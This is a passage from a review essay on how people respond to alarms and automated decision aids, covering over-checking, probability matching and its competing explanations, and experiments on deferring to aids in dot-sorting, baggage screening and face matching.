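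On either estimate, the students at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 were right to check, and those at 0.9 were right to comply without checking. Checking was a mistake only at 0.1. Manzey and colleagues fairly call it "over-checking", though the students lost about 30 points a block by it on the higher estimate and almost none on the lower one.

The longer check is harder to judge. Based on time alone, 14 seconds of ordering was worth about two points, enough that checking was not worthwhile at any true-alarm rate. Yet students in the third experiment completed about 59 orders, the same as students in the first block of the second experiment. If the extra six seconds reduced their ordering so little, they had no strong reason to stop checking.

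In the second experiment, students with the least reliable alarms made the most accurate decisions because they checked nearly every alarm. Students decided correctly on about 98% of alarms when the true-alarm rate was 0.1 and 95% when it was 0.3, but only 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9, where they often accepted alarms without checking them.

### Why would people rather risk a false alarm than a miss?

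Ignoring an alarm that is true 10% of the time carries the same risk of being wrong as complying with an alarm that is true 90% of the time. Students gained or lost the same number of points either way. But most students refused to take that risk when 10% of alarms were true, while many accepted it when 90% were true. The same asymmetry appeared in the fourth experiment, where students checked significantly more alarms when 30% were true than when 70% were.

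One possible reason is that the students thought misses were worse than the payoffs implied, perhaps because they were playing operators in a chemical plant. This would affect only one end of the scale, because the penalty for a miss determines the lower limit of the range for checking, while the penalty for a false response determines the upper limit. If students thought a miss was anywhere from slightly worse than the points suggested to three times as bad, checking made sense at 0.1 but still not at 0.9.

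Manzey and colleagues' other suggestion is that people are biased towards doing what an automatic system recommends, so they find it easier to forgive themselves for following a wrong alarm than for ignoring a right one. Günzler and Manzey set out to compare the two explanations in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*. Manzey and colleagues say the first results from that work support a general bias, but they ask for more research before anyone relies on it.

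Students' responses to green lights, which meant that a container was fine, also suggest that fear of a miss is not the whole explanation. In the second experiment, students whose green lights were right 93% of the time checked about 40% of them, although accepting one carried a 7% risk of a miss. At a true-alarm rate of 0.1, ignoring an alarm carried a 10% risk, and students checked nearly all of the alarms. The two risks are too similar to explain such a large difference in checking. Students seem to have been more willing to risk a miss when the light was green than when they would have had to overrule an alarm.

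But Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, found that people checked more with every kind of alarm system when the situation seemed riskier. The increase was largest for systems prone to false alarms. When the risk was high, people using these systems double-checked both alarms and silences more often, while people using systems prone to misses double-checked mainly silences.

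### How close do people come to the best policy?

Schuler's meta-analysis suggests that people switch from checking alarms to complying blindly at a true-alarm rate of about 0.70, where the fitted line for checking falls below the line for blind compliance. Schuler takes this as a sign that people check when they should. But the line for checking is based on only three articles, and the rate at which people should stop checking depends on how much time and effort a check takes, so no single rate is right for every task.

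In Schuler's own drone experiment, checking lost students more points than it could gain them. They scored 3.97 fewer tracking points on trials when they looked at the surveillance images than when they didn't, while a correct decision about a threat earned at most five points and a wrong one earned nothing. The lower limit for checking was therefore 0.79 and the upper limit 0.21, so checking was not worthwhile at any true-alarm rate. Students would have done best to ignore every alarm at true-alarm rates of 0.18, 0.33 and 0.46, and to accept every alarm at 0.57 and 0.67.

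The figure of 3.97 may be too high. Students who checked often may have been worse at tracking anyway, and students in general checked less and tracked better as the session went on. Both patterns would make checking look more harmful than it was. But even if each check lost only 2.4 points, that loss would have exceeded the gain in all five groups.

Few students found the best policy. In the first 25 trials, five of the 125 applied it to at least 90% of alarms, while 59 checked at least 90%. By the last 25 trials, 24 were following the best policy and 45 were checking nearly every alarm. This is partly excusable, because nobody had told the students how much they would lose by checking, and Schuler had not intended the loss to be so large.

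According to Schuler, students moved towards the best rate of blind compliance at every true-alarm rate except 0.46. At 0.46 they should have ignored every alarm, but they increasingly accepted alarms without checking. On Schuler's figures, ignoring an alarm at that rate earned an average of 2.7 points, accepting it earned 2.3, and checking it earned 1.0 after the loss in tracking. Students who switched from checking alarms to accepting them therefore gained an average of 1.3 points per alarm, only 0.4 less than if they had switched to ignoring them.

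Students gave up the most points by checking when alarms were least reliable. At a true-alarm rate of 0.18, ignoring an alarm earned about 4.1 points and checking it earned about 1.0, yet many students kept checking to the end. Manzey and colleagues' students also kept checking when alarms were mostly false, but they lost far less by doing so.

Schuler reports that the groups with true-alarm rates of 0.18 and 0.33 had the highest total scores, and suggests that this was because their strategies were closer to the best one. A simpler explanation is that students lost points for the time they took to report a threat, but not for correctly reporting none, so groups that faced fewer threats could earn more. Comparing students in the same group who checked at different rates would be a fairer test of whether the policy improves scores.

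## Why would someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones respond to only some?

An operator who can check an alarm has a good reason to respond to some and ignore others. The five students in the chemical plant who answered nearly half of their alarms at a true-alarm rate of 0.3 had no such reason, and could expect to earn less by doing so. Psychologists have puzzled over similar behaviour in people guessing which light will come on since the 1950s, and most explanations of mixed responding come from that work. Some of these explanations fit alarms badly, because an operator who ignores an alarm may never learn whether it was true, and because missing a true alarm and responding to a false one are seldom equally bad.

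### Searching for a pattern

People may match because they think the sequence follows a rule. Someone who always predicts a light that comes on 70% of the time will be right only 70% of the time, but finding a rule would let them be right every time. They would then predict each light exactly as often as it came on. Searching for a rule could therefore lead people to match even when there isn't one.

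Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, gave people a random sequence in the first half of a guessing task and a sequence with a pattern in the second half. People who had matched in the first half were more likely to find the pattern than people who had maximised (always guessed the more likely outcome). Some matchers seemed to be using a simpler strategy called "win-stay, lose-shift", in which they repeated a guess after it was right and switched after it was wrong. With two possible outcomes, this means always guessing whichever occurred last, so it produces perfect matching even in someone who doesn't know the odds.

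Even if matchers are good at finding patterns, that may not be why they match. Koehler and James point out that a person could name the likelier light every time and still watch for a pattern. In *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2009), they removed the patterns. They told 120 students that a computer was drawing marbles at random from a bag. Half the students watched 40 draws, 30 of one colour and 10 of the other, while the rest heard only the totals. The students then earned $0.50 for each correct guess about 20 more draws. Half the students guessed one draw at a time, and half said only how many times they would guess each colour, which left them no way to use a pattern.

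Students matched about as much without patterns as with them. Of the 102 students with usable answers, 46 exactly matched their own estimate of the odds and 14 maximised. In a repeat of the study, exact matching was most common among students who heard only totals and gave only totals. This may be partly because it is easier to match exactly with one number than with 20 separate guesses.

Ellerby and Tunney (2017), in *The Effects of Heuristics and Apophenia on Probabilistic Choice*, tried to stop people from seeing patterns in random events, a tendency called apophenia. They paid 120 people £0.02 for each correct guess about which of two light bulbs would flash, over 420 trials, and told half of them that there was no pattern. Another 60 people were told, after every ten guesses, only how many they had got right. Neither change affected how often people chose the likelier bulb. But neither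 made people less inclined to believe in a pattern, so the experiment could not show what happens when the belief goes away. A more informative result is that people's later ratings of their belief in a pattern had almost no relation to their choices in the last third of the task.

Real-world alarms often come in patterns. A loose sensor can set off a dozen false alarms in an hour, so it is reasonable for an operator to look for a pattern. Such an operator should respond differently after a true alarm than after a false one, and should have little evidence of a pattern if nobody reveals which alarms were true. In the chemical plant, students got no such feedback in the two blocks that counted, which rules out win-stay, lose-shift. Some could have been applying a rule they thought they had spotted during practice. But half of the students at the middle true-alarm rates mixed their responses,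 and it seems unlikely that so many were following imaginary rules.

### Matching as a first thought

Koehler and James call their explanation expectation matching. People who hear that a die has seven green faces and three red ones quickly work out that ten rolls should give about seven greens, and this kind of calculation is usually helpful. When they have to bet on each roll, they bet on green seven times and red three times because that is the result they expect. Betting on green every time would win more, but many people never think of it.

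Many matchers recognise that maximising is the better strategy once it is described to them. In the marble study, 18 of the 46 exact matchers later ranked maximising above matching when the researchers described both. Only one of the 14 maximisers ranked matching higher.

James and Koehler tested the mechanism more directly in *Banking on a Bad Bet* (2011). One group bet once on each of ten different games, such as a wheel of fortune and a draw from a bingo cage, and the other group bet ten times on a single game. Every game had one outcome with a 70% chance, so the best strategy for both groups was to bet on the likelier outcome every time. But playing ten different games doesn't lead people to think of a total of seven likelier outcomes and three less likely ones. According to Koehler and James, only 3% of the people with different games matched exactly, compared with 38% of those who repeated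 one game. In the group with different games, 70% maximised, compared with 44% in the other group.

People who reflect more also match less. West and Stanovich, in *Is probability matching smart?*, found that fewer than half of 1,557 students maximised. Those who did had higher scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and were less likely to believe that a long run of one outcome makes the other more likely. In Ellerby and Tunney's experiments, people rated on a five-point scale how far they had relied on intuition or strategy. Each extra point towards strategy was associated with choosing the more likely bulb about 7 percentage points more often. These are only correlations, and people who had maximised may have described it as a strategy afterwards.

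Experiments on divided attention complicate the view that matching is an intuition. If deliberation stops people from matching, people with less attention to spare should match more. But Wolford and colleagues found that people with a second task matched less, and Otto and colleagues found no difference. Koehler and James suggest that matching is easy to think of but tiresome to carry out, since a matcher has to keep track of how often they have made each choice. They knew of no experiment that had tested this directly.

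An operator might reason that if three in ten alarms are real, they should answer three in ten. This idea should come most easily to someone who knows the true-alarm rate and faces a long run of identical alarms, and less easily to someone who treats each alarm as a separate event. If operators do reason this way, their response rate should equal the true-alarm rate. It should not change when missing a problem becomes more harmful, because the reasoning ignores the consequences of errors.

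### People who are still learning

Someone who matches may just need more practice. In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy paid people for correct predictions and told them after every 50 trials how well they had done and how well they could have done with the best strategy. They counted anyone who chose the likelier outcome at least 50 times in a row as maximising. Six of 16 people did so in an experiment with 300 trials, and eight of 12 in one with 1,800. Practice helped, but a third of the second group never maximised, despite regular feedback that a better strategy existed.

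Feedback seems to do more than teach people the odds. Koehler and James describe an experiment by Newell and Rakow in which everyone knew the odds from the start. People who saw the outcomes gradually moved further towards maximising than people who did not, although the outcomes added no information about the odds. Koehler and James think this may be simple conditioning, in which people gradually make the likelier choice more often because it is rewarded more often.

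However, understanding the odds can improve people's choices more than practice does. In Ellerby and Tunney's first experiment, people who had been told the odds chose the more likely bulb on 85% of the first ten trials, while those who had to learn the odds chose it on 79% of the last ten of 420 trials.

For operators, learning of this kind could be dangerous, because conditioning favours whichever response is usually right, which may be the wrong policy. At a true-alarm rate of 0.05, ignoring an alarm is right 95% of the time, so operators would learn to ignore alarms even if a miss were a hundred times as bad as a false response. A disaster might change their minds, but they could go years without one. They may also stop getting feedback, since an operator who ignores an alarm may never find out whether it was true, whereas a person guessing lights sees the outcome whatever they guess.

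Conditioning can't fully explain why students' response rates in the chemical plant experiment became more extreme from the first block to the second, because nobody told them which responses had been right. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey describe what is almost certainly the same experiment and mention that students saw their overall performance between the two blocks. Seeing it could have prompted some of them to reconsider their policy, but could not have rewarded individual choices.

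### Is matching the default?

Saldana and colleagues argue that matching is an effortful strategy that people use only when a task is easy. Participants chose between two shapes or among three. The best shape was correct 70% of the time in both versions, and with three shapes each of the others was correct 15% of the time. In the last 60 of 240 trials, five of 20 people maximised with two shapes and 12 of 20 did so with three. Doubling the number of trials made little difference. In new groups of 39, 13 people maximised with two shapes and 26 did so with three.

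One possible explanation is that people search for patterns when there are two shapes, but give up when there are three because the sequence is harder to remember. Twenty Guinea baboons did the same tasks for food, and all ended up maximising whether there were two shapes or three, so maximising probably doesn't require careful deliberation.

Saldana and colleagues' argument has gaps. They did not measure whether anyone was searching for patterns, and they acknowledge that their view is hard to reconcile with Koehler and James's marble experiment. They also worded the instructions to make people think about one trial at a time, which should weaken expectation matching. The baboons did not always maximise either. When a wrong choice only meant having to touch the correct shape before getting the food, two of 13 maximised, and most of the others kept touching the same part of the screen.

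Even so, all-or-none responding may reveal little about an operator's reasoning. In *Maximizing as satisficing*, Schulze, Gaissmaier and Newell found that some groups missed a real pattern because they had accepted maximising as "good enough" and stopped looking. An operator who answers every alarm may have worked out the response threshold, or may just have wanted a simple rule.

Saldana and colleagues found the most matching in choices between two options, and an operator who can only respond to an alarm or ignore it faces such a choice. They would therefore expect operators to match more with this kind of alarm than with one that calls for a choice among several actions.

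### A threshold that wobbles

Operators could also respond to only some alarms because their threshold for responding varies. Suppose an operator responds to at least a 30% chance of a real problem when anxious, but requires at least a 60% chance when calm. If 45% of alarms are true, this operator responds when anxious and not when calm. If an operator's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, their response rate will match the true-alarm rate perfectly without their trying to match it, just as thresholds spread evenly across a group can make the group's average match.

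Wozny, Beierholm and Shams (2010), in *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception*, represented matching with a random cutoff of this kind. Their 146 participants saw brief flashes and heard bursts of noise, sometimes from the same place, and pointed to where each had come from. Doing this well requires judging whether the flash and the noise had a common cause. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of separate causes could always assume separate causes, blend the two possible answers, or assume separate causes on 70% of such occasions. Matching, the last of these, best fitted 82 of the 110 people whose data clearly favoured one strategy. Blending best fitted 18, and always assuming the likelier cause best fitted 10. The study didn't test a cutoff that varies only slightly, so the result can't distinguish matching from ordinary random variation in people's judgements.

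Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, tested for matching by showing people the same trials twice. Three graduate students with experience of such experiments judged the order of a faint black spot and a faint white one, both obscured by visual noise. In each of 33 blocks, 50 trials were repeated with exactly the same noise. A matcher would often answer the same trial differently the second time, because each answer is a new random draw. The students were more consistent than a matcher would be. Murray and colleagues also found that people can perform better on such tasks than any matcher could. Their evidence from beginners was weaker, and they accept that beginners may match.

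"Posterior" in their title means the probability after a person has considered the evidence. An operator who matched in this way would respond to an alarm 80% of the time if a gauge suggested an 80% chance of a real problem, and 10% of the time if it suggested a 10% chance. The overall response rate would still equal the true-alarm rate if the operator's probabilities were accurate, because they would average out to that rate. But the operator would waste some of the evidence. With a d' of 2, half of all alarms true and the two kinds of error equally bad, they would be right about 78% of the time, compared with 84% for someone who responded whenever a real problem was more likely than not.

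When operators have no evidence about individual alarms, posterior matching is the same as ordinary matching. A varying threshold can produce other patterns. If it usually stays near one value, response rates will rise steeply as the true-alarm rate passes that value and level off on either side. Response rates will also depend on how serious each kind of error is, and will move closer to 0% or 100% if practice steadies the threshold.

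### When there are rivals, or fruit left on the trees

In some situations, dividing one's choices works better than always choosing the same option. Ellerby and Tunney (2019), in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, give the example of two areas of forest, one producing seven items of food a day and the other three. A forager can visit one area a day and collect what has built up there. After two days in the richer area, the poorer one will have nine items by the third day and is the better choice. If the forager can collect at most ten items a day, the best plan in the long run is to visit the richer and poorer areas in a ratio of exactly seven to three. Ellerby and Tunney suggest that people inherited a habit of dividing their choices from ancestors who lived by foraging.

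Competition can have the same effect. Alpern and Broom (2026), in *Competitive Search with a Faulty Satnav (GPS)*, analyse a race for treasure among people whose satnavs all point down the same road, which is the right one with a known probability. Those who arrive first share the treasure equally. Suppose there are two roads, the satnav is right 70% of the time, and 100 searchers are after 100 coins. If they all follow the satnav, each can expect 0.7 coins, and a searcher who took the other road alone could expect 30. If 70 follow it and 30 take the other road, everyone can expect one coin (0.7 × 100/70 for the followers and 0.3 × 100/30 for the rest), and nobody gains by switching.

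Alpern and Broom prove that the stable probability of following the satnav is higher with fewer searchers and approaches the satnav's reliability as their number grows. With five searchers and four roads, for example, each searcher should follow the satnav with probability 0.53 if it is right half the time, and 0.78 if it is right three-quarters of the time. A lone searcher with one chance should always follow the satnav if it is more reliable than choosing a road at random.

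A lone operator is like that last searcher. Other people's responses don't reduce the benefit of catching a real problem, and ignored alarms don't accumulate, as fruit does, to make the next response more valuable. The argument does apply when several people hear the same alarm and only one needs to respond, since sending all of them would be wasteful. But a rota would work better than having each person decide at random.

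Foraging might still explain why matching comes readily to mind. If so, it would affect operators through intuition, and the foraging explanation would make no separate prediction about alarms. The baboons' behaviour fits this idea poorly, because they also forage but maximised.

### Explanations specific to alarms

Operators may be reluctant to ignore warnings, perhaps because they are biased towards following automatic systems, as Manzey and colleagues suggested of students who checked too many alarms. This reluctance would raise response rates at every true-alarm rate, most visibly where most alarms are false. But if it were strong, people would answer every alarm, so something else must explain why they answer only some.

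A bias towards action would have much the same effect. People may feel better about doing something than about doing nothing. In most alarm experiments, following the alarm also means acting, so the results don't show which of the two matters.

Operators may also divide their attention between safety and another task. Wiczorek and Manzey think students answered nearly every alarm when the true-alarm rate was high enough to justify the time, and otherwise concentrated on ordering chemicals. That would be sensible, but it doesn't explain why students answered some of the less reliable alarms. At a true-alarm rate of 0.3, responding lost points on average even without counting the time it took, so a student who wanted more time for ordering had two reasons to ignore every alarm.

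The students who mixed their responses answered far more alarms when a larger share were true, so they were probably not hedging against their own doubts about the alarm. Someone hedging in this way should respond to about half the alarms at every true-alarm rate. If missing a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one, a person who responds to a random half can expect to be right half the time whatever the rate is, which is the best guarantee available to someone who has no idea how reliable the alarm is.

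### Which explanations fit what operators do?

Three findings from alarm experiments help narrow the list of possible explanations. People who respond to only some alarms tend to respond to a larger share than prove true. With practice, people move closer to responding to all alarms or none. People facing the same alarm also differ widely in how often they respond.

| Explanation | Responding above the true-alarm rate | More extreme with practice | Large differences between people |
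|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern search | No | Yes, if people give up | Yes, if only some people search |
| Expectation matching | No | Yes, if people think again | Yes, some think again sooner |
| Learning | Only early on | Yes | Yes, some learn faster |
| Wobbling threshold | Yes, if it is usually low | Yes, if it steadies | Yes, thresholds differ |
| Diversifying among rivals | Slightly, with few rivals | No | No |
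| Reluctance to ignore, or bias towards action | Yes | No | Yes, in strength |
| Hedging against doubt | Only at rates below 0.5 | Yes, if doubts fade | Yes, in how unsure people are |

In guessing tasks, people who depart from matching usually choose the likelier outcome more often than it occurs. If the same thing happened with alarms, people would respond to a smaller share of alarms than were true when most alarms were false. The mixed responders in the chemical plant instead responded to a larger share than were true, even at a true-alarm rate of 0.5, where true and false alarms were equally likely. None of the explanations from guessing tasks accounts for this unless the operator also leans towards responding.

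Misjudging how often the alarms were true can't explain the mixed responses either. According to Wiczorek and Manzey, students overestimated the true-alarm rate when it was 0.1 but underestimated it when it was 0.7, and the mixed responders answered too many alarms in both groups. Trust is an even weaker explanation, because students' response rates correlated at 0.65 with their estimates of the true-alarm rate but only 0.35 with their reported trust in the alarms, and trust did not account for the link between estimates and responses.

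Not all students leaned towards responding, though. A third of those at a true-alarm rate of 0.5 ignored nearly every alarm. They may have been more calculating than the others, since responding and ignoring earned equal points at that rate, but ignoring alarms required less clicking.

Two explanations remain for people who respond to only some alarms. They may match their response rate to the true-alarm rate, then add extra responses because they dislike ignoring a warning. Or they may have a low threshold for responding that varies. The next table compares both predictions with these people's average response rates. The first prediction adds 14 percentage points to the true-alarm rate. The second assumes that the threshold follows a bell-shaped curve centered on 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.33.

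| True-alarm rate | Mixed responders | Matching plus 14 points | Wobbling threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.3 | 47% | 44% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 64% | 66% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 84% | 85% |

Both accounts fit well, but that is weak evidence for either, because their parameters were chosen to fit four averages from about 20 people. We can't tell from these data which is right. Learning is compatible with both, since practice could make a threshold more stable or lead someone who matches probabilities to think of a better policy.

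### An experiment to separate the survivors

An experimenter could change the penalty for a false response while keeping the true-alarm rate at 0.7. If a false response became four times as bad as a miss, the response threshold would rise from 0.50 to 0.80. People whose threshold fluctuates should then respond much less often. If their average threshold also rose by 0.30, the mixed responders would go from answering about 85% of alarms to about 55%. Matchers should still answer about 84%. Raising the penalty for a miss would be a weaker test, because it could also make people more reluctant to ignore a warning.

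A second test would ask participants for totals, as the marble study did. They would say in advance how many of the next 20 alarms they wanted to answer, and a computer would choose which ones. At a true-alarm rate of 0.3, a matcher would say six, or about nine with the extra responses. People with a wobbling threshold would make only one decision for each set of 20, so they should say 0 or 20, though some might change their answer between sets. Koehler and James's students kept matching when they gave totals, which favours expectation matching, but they were guessing colours and had no warning to ignore.

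The same experiment could test whether extra responses come from a reluctance to ignore alarms or from a bias towards action. For half the participants, the plant would rework every container that set off an alarm unless the participant clicked to stop it. People who dislike overruling an alarm would still let most of the rework go ahead. People who like to act would click more, and so follow fewer alarms than participants who had to click to start the rework.

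Testing all of this would require each person's results at several true-alarm rates, without feedback on single alarms. Giving a second group feedback would then show how much of the shift towards all-or-none responding comes from seeing which alarms were true.

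## Do people also match when an automated aid gives a verdict on every case?

Many automated aids give a verdict of "signal" or "no signal" on every case, while the operator looks at the same case. A baggage screener, for example, sees both the X-ray image and the aid's verdict. The operator has to combine that verdict with their own judgment, and needs a policy for cases where the two conflict.

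A matcher in this setting would defer to the aid with a probability equal to its accuracy. If the aid is right 93% of the time, the matcher accepts its verdict on a random 93% of cases and uses their own judgement on the other 7%. Bartlett and McCarley wrote this down as a formula in 2017. If R is the aid's accuracy, then

team hit rate = R × aid's hit rate + (1 − R) × operator's hit rate

team false-alarm rate = R × aid's false-alarm rate + (1 − R) × operator's false-alarm rate

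where "team" refers to the final answers the operator gives with the aid's help.

Deferring to the aid changes an operator's answer only when the two disagree, so a matcher's final answers agree with the aid's more often than R. Suppose half of all cases are signals, the aid has a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 7%, and the operator alone has rates of 80% and 20%. Without any deferring, the operator and the aid agree on 76% of cases. A matcher, who defers on 93% of cases, ends up agreeing with the aid on 98%. An operator whose final answers agree with the aid's on 93% of cases is deferring on only about 71%.

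As with alarms, the share of verdicts a person follows doesn't show how well they choose which to follow. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in 66.7% of cases and a person who follows its verdict in 66.7% of cases. That person could be right every time or only a third of the time, depending on which verdicts they overrule.

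The aid's accuracy can also differ greatly from its true-alarm rate. In the example, both are 93% when half of all cases are signals. If only 5% are signals, the aid is still 93% accurate, but just 41% of its "signal" verdicts are true. An operator who matched the aid's accuracy would defer to 93% of those verdicts, while one who matched its true-alarm rate, as alarm researchers describe, would respond to 41%. Experiments with accurate aids and common signals therefore provide little direct evidence about responses to alarms that are mostly false.

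### Seven ways to combine two opinions

Bartlett and McCarley compared matching with six other rules. The table shows each rule applied to the same aid and operator. The operator alone has a d' of 1.68, and the aid alone has a d' of 2.95.

| Rule | How the final answer is reached | Team d' |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | If the two disagree, choose between them at random | 2.21 |
| Probability matching | If they disagree, go with the aid 93% of the time | 2.82 |
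| No/no | Answer "no signal" only if both say so | 2.85 |
| Best decides | Always use the answer of whichever is more sensitive | 2.95 |
| Contingent criterion | Demand less evidence after "signal" and more after "no signal", by the ideal amounts | 3.09 |
| Uniform weighting | Average the strength of both sets of evidence equally | 3.28 |
| Optimal weighting | Average them, giving more weight to the more sensitive | 3.40 |

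For matching, the team's hit rate is 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.80 = 0.921 and its false-alarm rate is 0.93 × 0.07 + 0.07 × 0.20 = 0.079, so its d' is 2.82. A coin-flipper's hit and false-alarm rates are halfway between the aid's and the operator's, at 0.865 and 0.135. Optimal weighting gives a d' of √(d'² of operator + d'² of aid) if the operator's and the aid's errors are independent.

The two weighting rules require the aid to report how strong its evidence is. If the aid gives only a yes or no, the operator's best strategy is to follow the contingent criterion model.

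Coin flipping and matching both do worse than "best decides", which here means copying the aid. An operator who defers to the aid at random, however often, gets hit and false-alarm rates between their own and the aid's, so they can never outperform the better of the two.

### Sorting blue dots from orange

Bartlett and McCarley's three experiments each had usable data from 36 people, who judged whether images of random blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. The task was hard because each dot had only a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. Participants judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that gave its verdict before each image appeared. They knew the aid was right 93% of the time, and after every image they learned whether their own answer had been right.

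The aid raised people's accuracy from about 84% to about 90%, but they would have scored 93% if they had copied its verdict on every case.

Averaged over all three experiments, people's d' was closest to the predictions of the two least efficient rules, matching (0.11 too high) and coin flipping (0.27 too low). The other rules' predictions were too high by 0.29 for best decides, 0.46 for no/no, 0.69 for the ideal contingent criterion, 0.92 for uniform weighting and 1.00 for optimal weighting. The 95% interval for matching's error, −0.01 to 0.22, only just includes zero.

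In two of the experiments, the aid also rated the strength of its evidence, and in one of these two, participants gained or lost five points for each answer. Neither the ratings nor the points clearly improved performance. People seem to have ignored the ratings, although a simple rule such as "overrule the aid only when its rating is low" would have helped them. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley (2020) reports that pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than individuals combined theirs with an aid's, so the difficulty isn't simply an inability to combine two opinions.

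Bartlett and McCarley doubt that their participants were matching, despite the similar d'. A matcher would nearly always answer "signal" after the aid did, whether or not the aid was right. The participants leaned towards the aid's answer far less than that, and slightly less than coin-flippers would have. Yet they were more accurate than coin-flippers, which is easier to explain if they chose fairly well when to overrule the aid. The estimates of how far they leaned are rough, since each participant saw only about seven wrong verdicts.

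If people had deferred to the aid at random, their rise from 84% to 90% correct would imply that they deferred on about two-thirds of cases, well short of 93%. Mixed responders in the alarm experiments erred in the opposite direction, by responding to more alarms than were true. Manzey and colleagues suggested a general bias towards following automatic systems, which should have made people using the aid defer too much. Perhaps the bias applies mainly to warnings, or to people with no evidence of their own.

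Individuals again differed widely around the average. When Bartlett and McCarley fitted a model in which each person defers at their own fixed rate, the best-fitting rates were evenly spread between 0 and 1, with no cluster at 0.93 or anywhere else. The model apparently allowed no wider spread than this, so it could not have represented a group split between people who nearly always deferred and people who almost never did.

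A contingent criterion model fitted equally well on the assumption that people moved their criterion in the right direction after each verdict, but only about half as far as they should. Bartlett and McCarley lean towards this explanation because it explains everyone's behaviour by one consistent habit, and because people adjust their criteria too little in many other tasks. If it is right, people should overrule the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, whereas someone who defers at random would be equally likely to overrule it on easy and hard images.

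### Better aids, worse use

Varying the aid's accuracy gives a better test of matching, because a matcher should defer more often to a more accurate aid. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the two more accurate aids improved people's performance. But people used the 60% aid almost as well as possible, and fell further short of the best possible use as the aid became more accurate.

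Matching predicts nearly the opposite. The next table gives the expected d' for an operator who is right 80% of the time without an aid (a d' of 1.68), assuming that half the cases are signals and that each aid makes both kinds of error equally often. "Half shift" means moving the criterion half as far as the ideal.

| Aid's accuracy | Coin flip | Matching | Contingent criterion, half shift | Contingent criterion, ideal |
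|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.05 | 0.94 | 1.72 | 1.73 |
| 85% | 1.87 | 2.01 | 2.25 | 2.43 |
| 96% | 2.35 | 3.36 | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Someone who deferred to the 60% aid on 60% of cases would be right only 68% of the time, compared with 80% if they ignored it. Matching therefore falls furthest short of the ideal with the worst aid and comes closer as the aid improves. Coin flipping also does badly with the worst aid. Only the operator who shifts too little shows the pattern that Bartlett and McCarley found. With a 60% aid the ideal shift is tiny, so making half of it barely reduces accuracy, but with a 96% aid the ideal shift is large and half of it is much too small.

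Participants' own accuracy may have differed from 80%, but the argument holds for anyone clearly better than the worst aid. This is stronger evidence against matching than the dot experiments with a single aid, where a d' near the matching prediction could be a coincidence.

*Leaving money on the table* (2025) describes a similar result in 127 people. Aid reliability and task difficulty varied between groups, and every group fell short of the ideal. The shortfall was largest with the most reliable aid and with the hardest task, and it substantially reduced accuracy. The comparison was fair because the supplement, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, defines the ideal as the best use of a yes-or-no verdict rather than as optimal weighting, which would require information that such an aid does not give.

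People in that study apparently did not increase their dependence on the aid enough when it was more reliable or when they needed it more. A matcher would also ignore the difficulty of the task, since matching depends only on the aid's reliability. The effect of reliability is harder to reconcile with matching, because matchers should have come closer to the ideal as the aid approached perfection.

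### Knives in luggage and faces in passports

If people matched, they should defer equally to two equally accurate aids, whatever the task. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) provides a check, because its aid was right 93% of the time, like the one in the dot experiments. Participants looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images of luggage. Over three experiments, the researchers varied whether the aid's verdict came before or after the image, how sure participants could be of the knife's appearance, and how common knives were.

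In all three, people performed closest to the coin-flip rule. They used the aid less effectively than the people who sorted dots had, although both aids were equally accurate. Accuracy alone therefore can't have determined how much people deferred. One possible reason is that searching a cluttered image can produce very convincing evidence of a knife but only weak evidence that there isn't one. Someone who has searched a bag and found nothing may trust that search too much when the aid reports a knife.

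Results are similar in face matching, where people decide whether two photographs show the same person, as a border officer does with a passport. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed five experiments by Carragher and Hancock (2022) in which a simulated facial recognition system helped people decide. The participants did worse than the system would have done alone, and the least efficient rules again came closest to their performance.

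According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person using such a system was less accurate than the system alone, but a relatively skilled subgroup achieved "collaborative accuracy gains". If this means that they beat both the system and their own unaided performance, they must have known something about which verdicts to accept, because deferring at random never beats the better of the two.

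### Why a similar score doesn't reveal the method

People can reach the same accuracy in quite different ways. The table shows how often the earlier operator, who is right 80% of the time, would accept the verdict of the aid that is right 93% of the time when it conflicts with the operator's own opinion. The rates are given separately for cases where the aid is right and cases where it is wrong.

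| Rule | Gives way when the aid is right | Gives way when the aid is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 86.5% |
| Matching | 93% | 93% | 92.1% |
| Contingent criterion, half shift | 73% | 34% | 91.7% |
| Contingent criterion, ideal | 96% | 70% | 93.9% |

Matching and the half shift differ by less than half a percentage point in accuracy, with d' values of 2.82 and 2.77. The interval around Bartlett and McCarley's estimate of matching's error was more than four times as wide as that difference. But an operator who matches accepts 93% of the wrong verdicts they initially disagreed with, while an operator who uses the half shift accepts only 34%. The half-shift operator corrects fewer of their own mistakes but makes up for it by keeping more of their correct answers.

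This difference matters to anyone who employs people to catch an aid's errors. An operator who matches misses nearly all of those errors, and replacing that operator with the aid alone would slightly improve accuracy. Operators who shift too little catch many of the errors, and would do even better if advised to defer to the aid unless they are very sure.

Bartlett and McCarley still recommend the matching formula to designers who want a rough forecast of how well people will do with an aid. It worked for their 93% aid, but the baggage results suggest that it would overestimate performance on some tasks, and the results with a 60% aid suggest that it would underestimate performance with poor aids.

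### What single decisions can show

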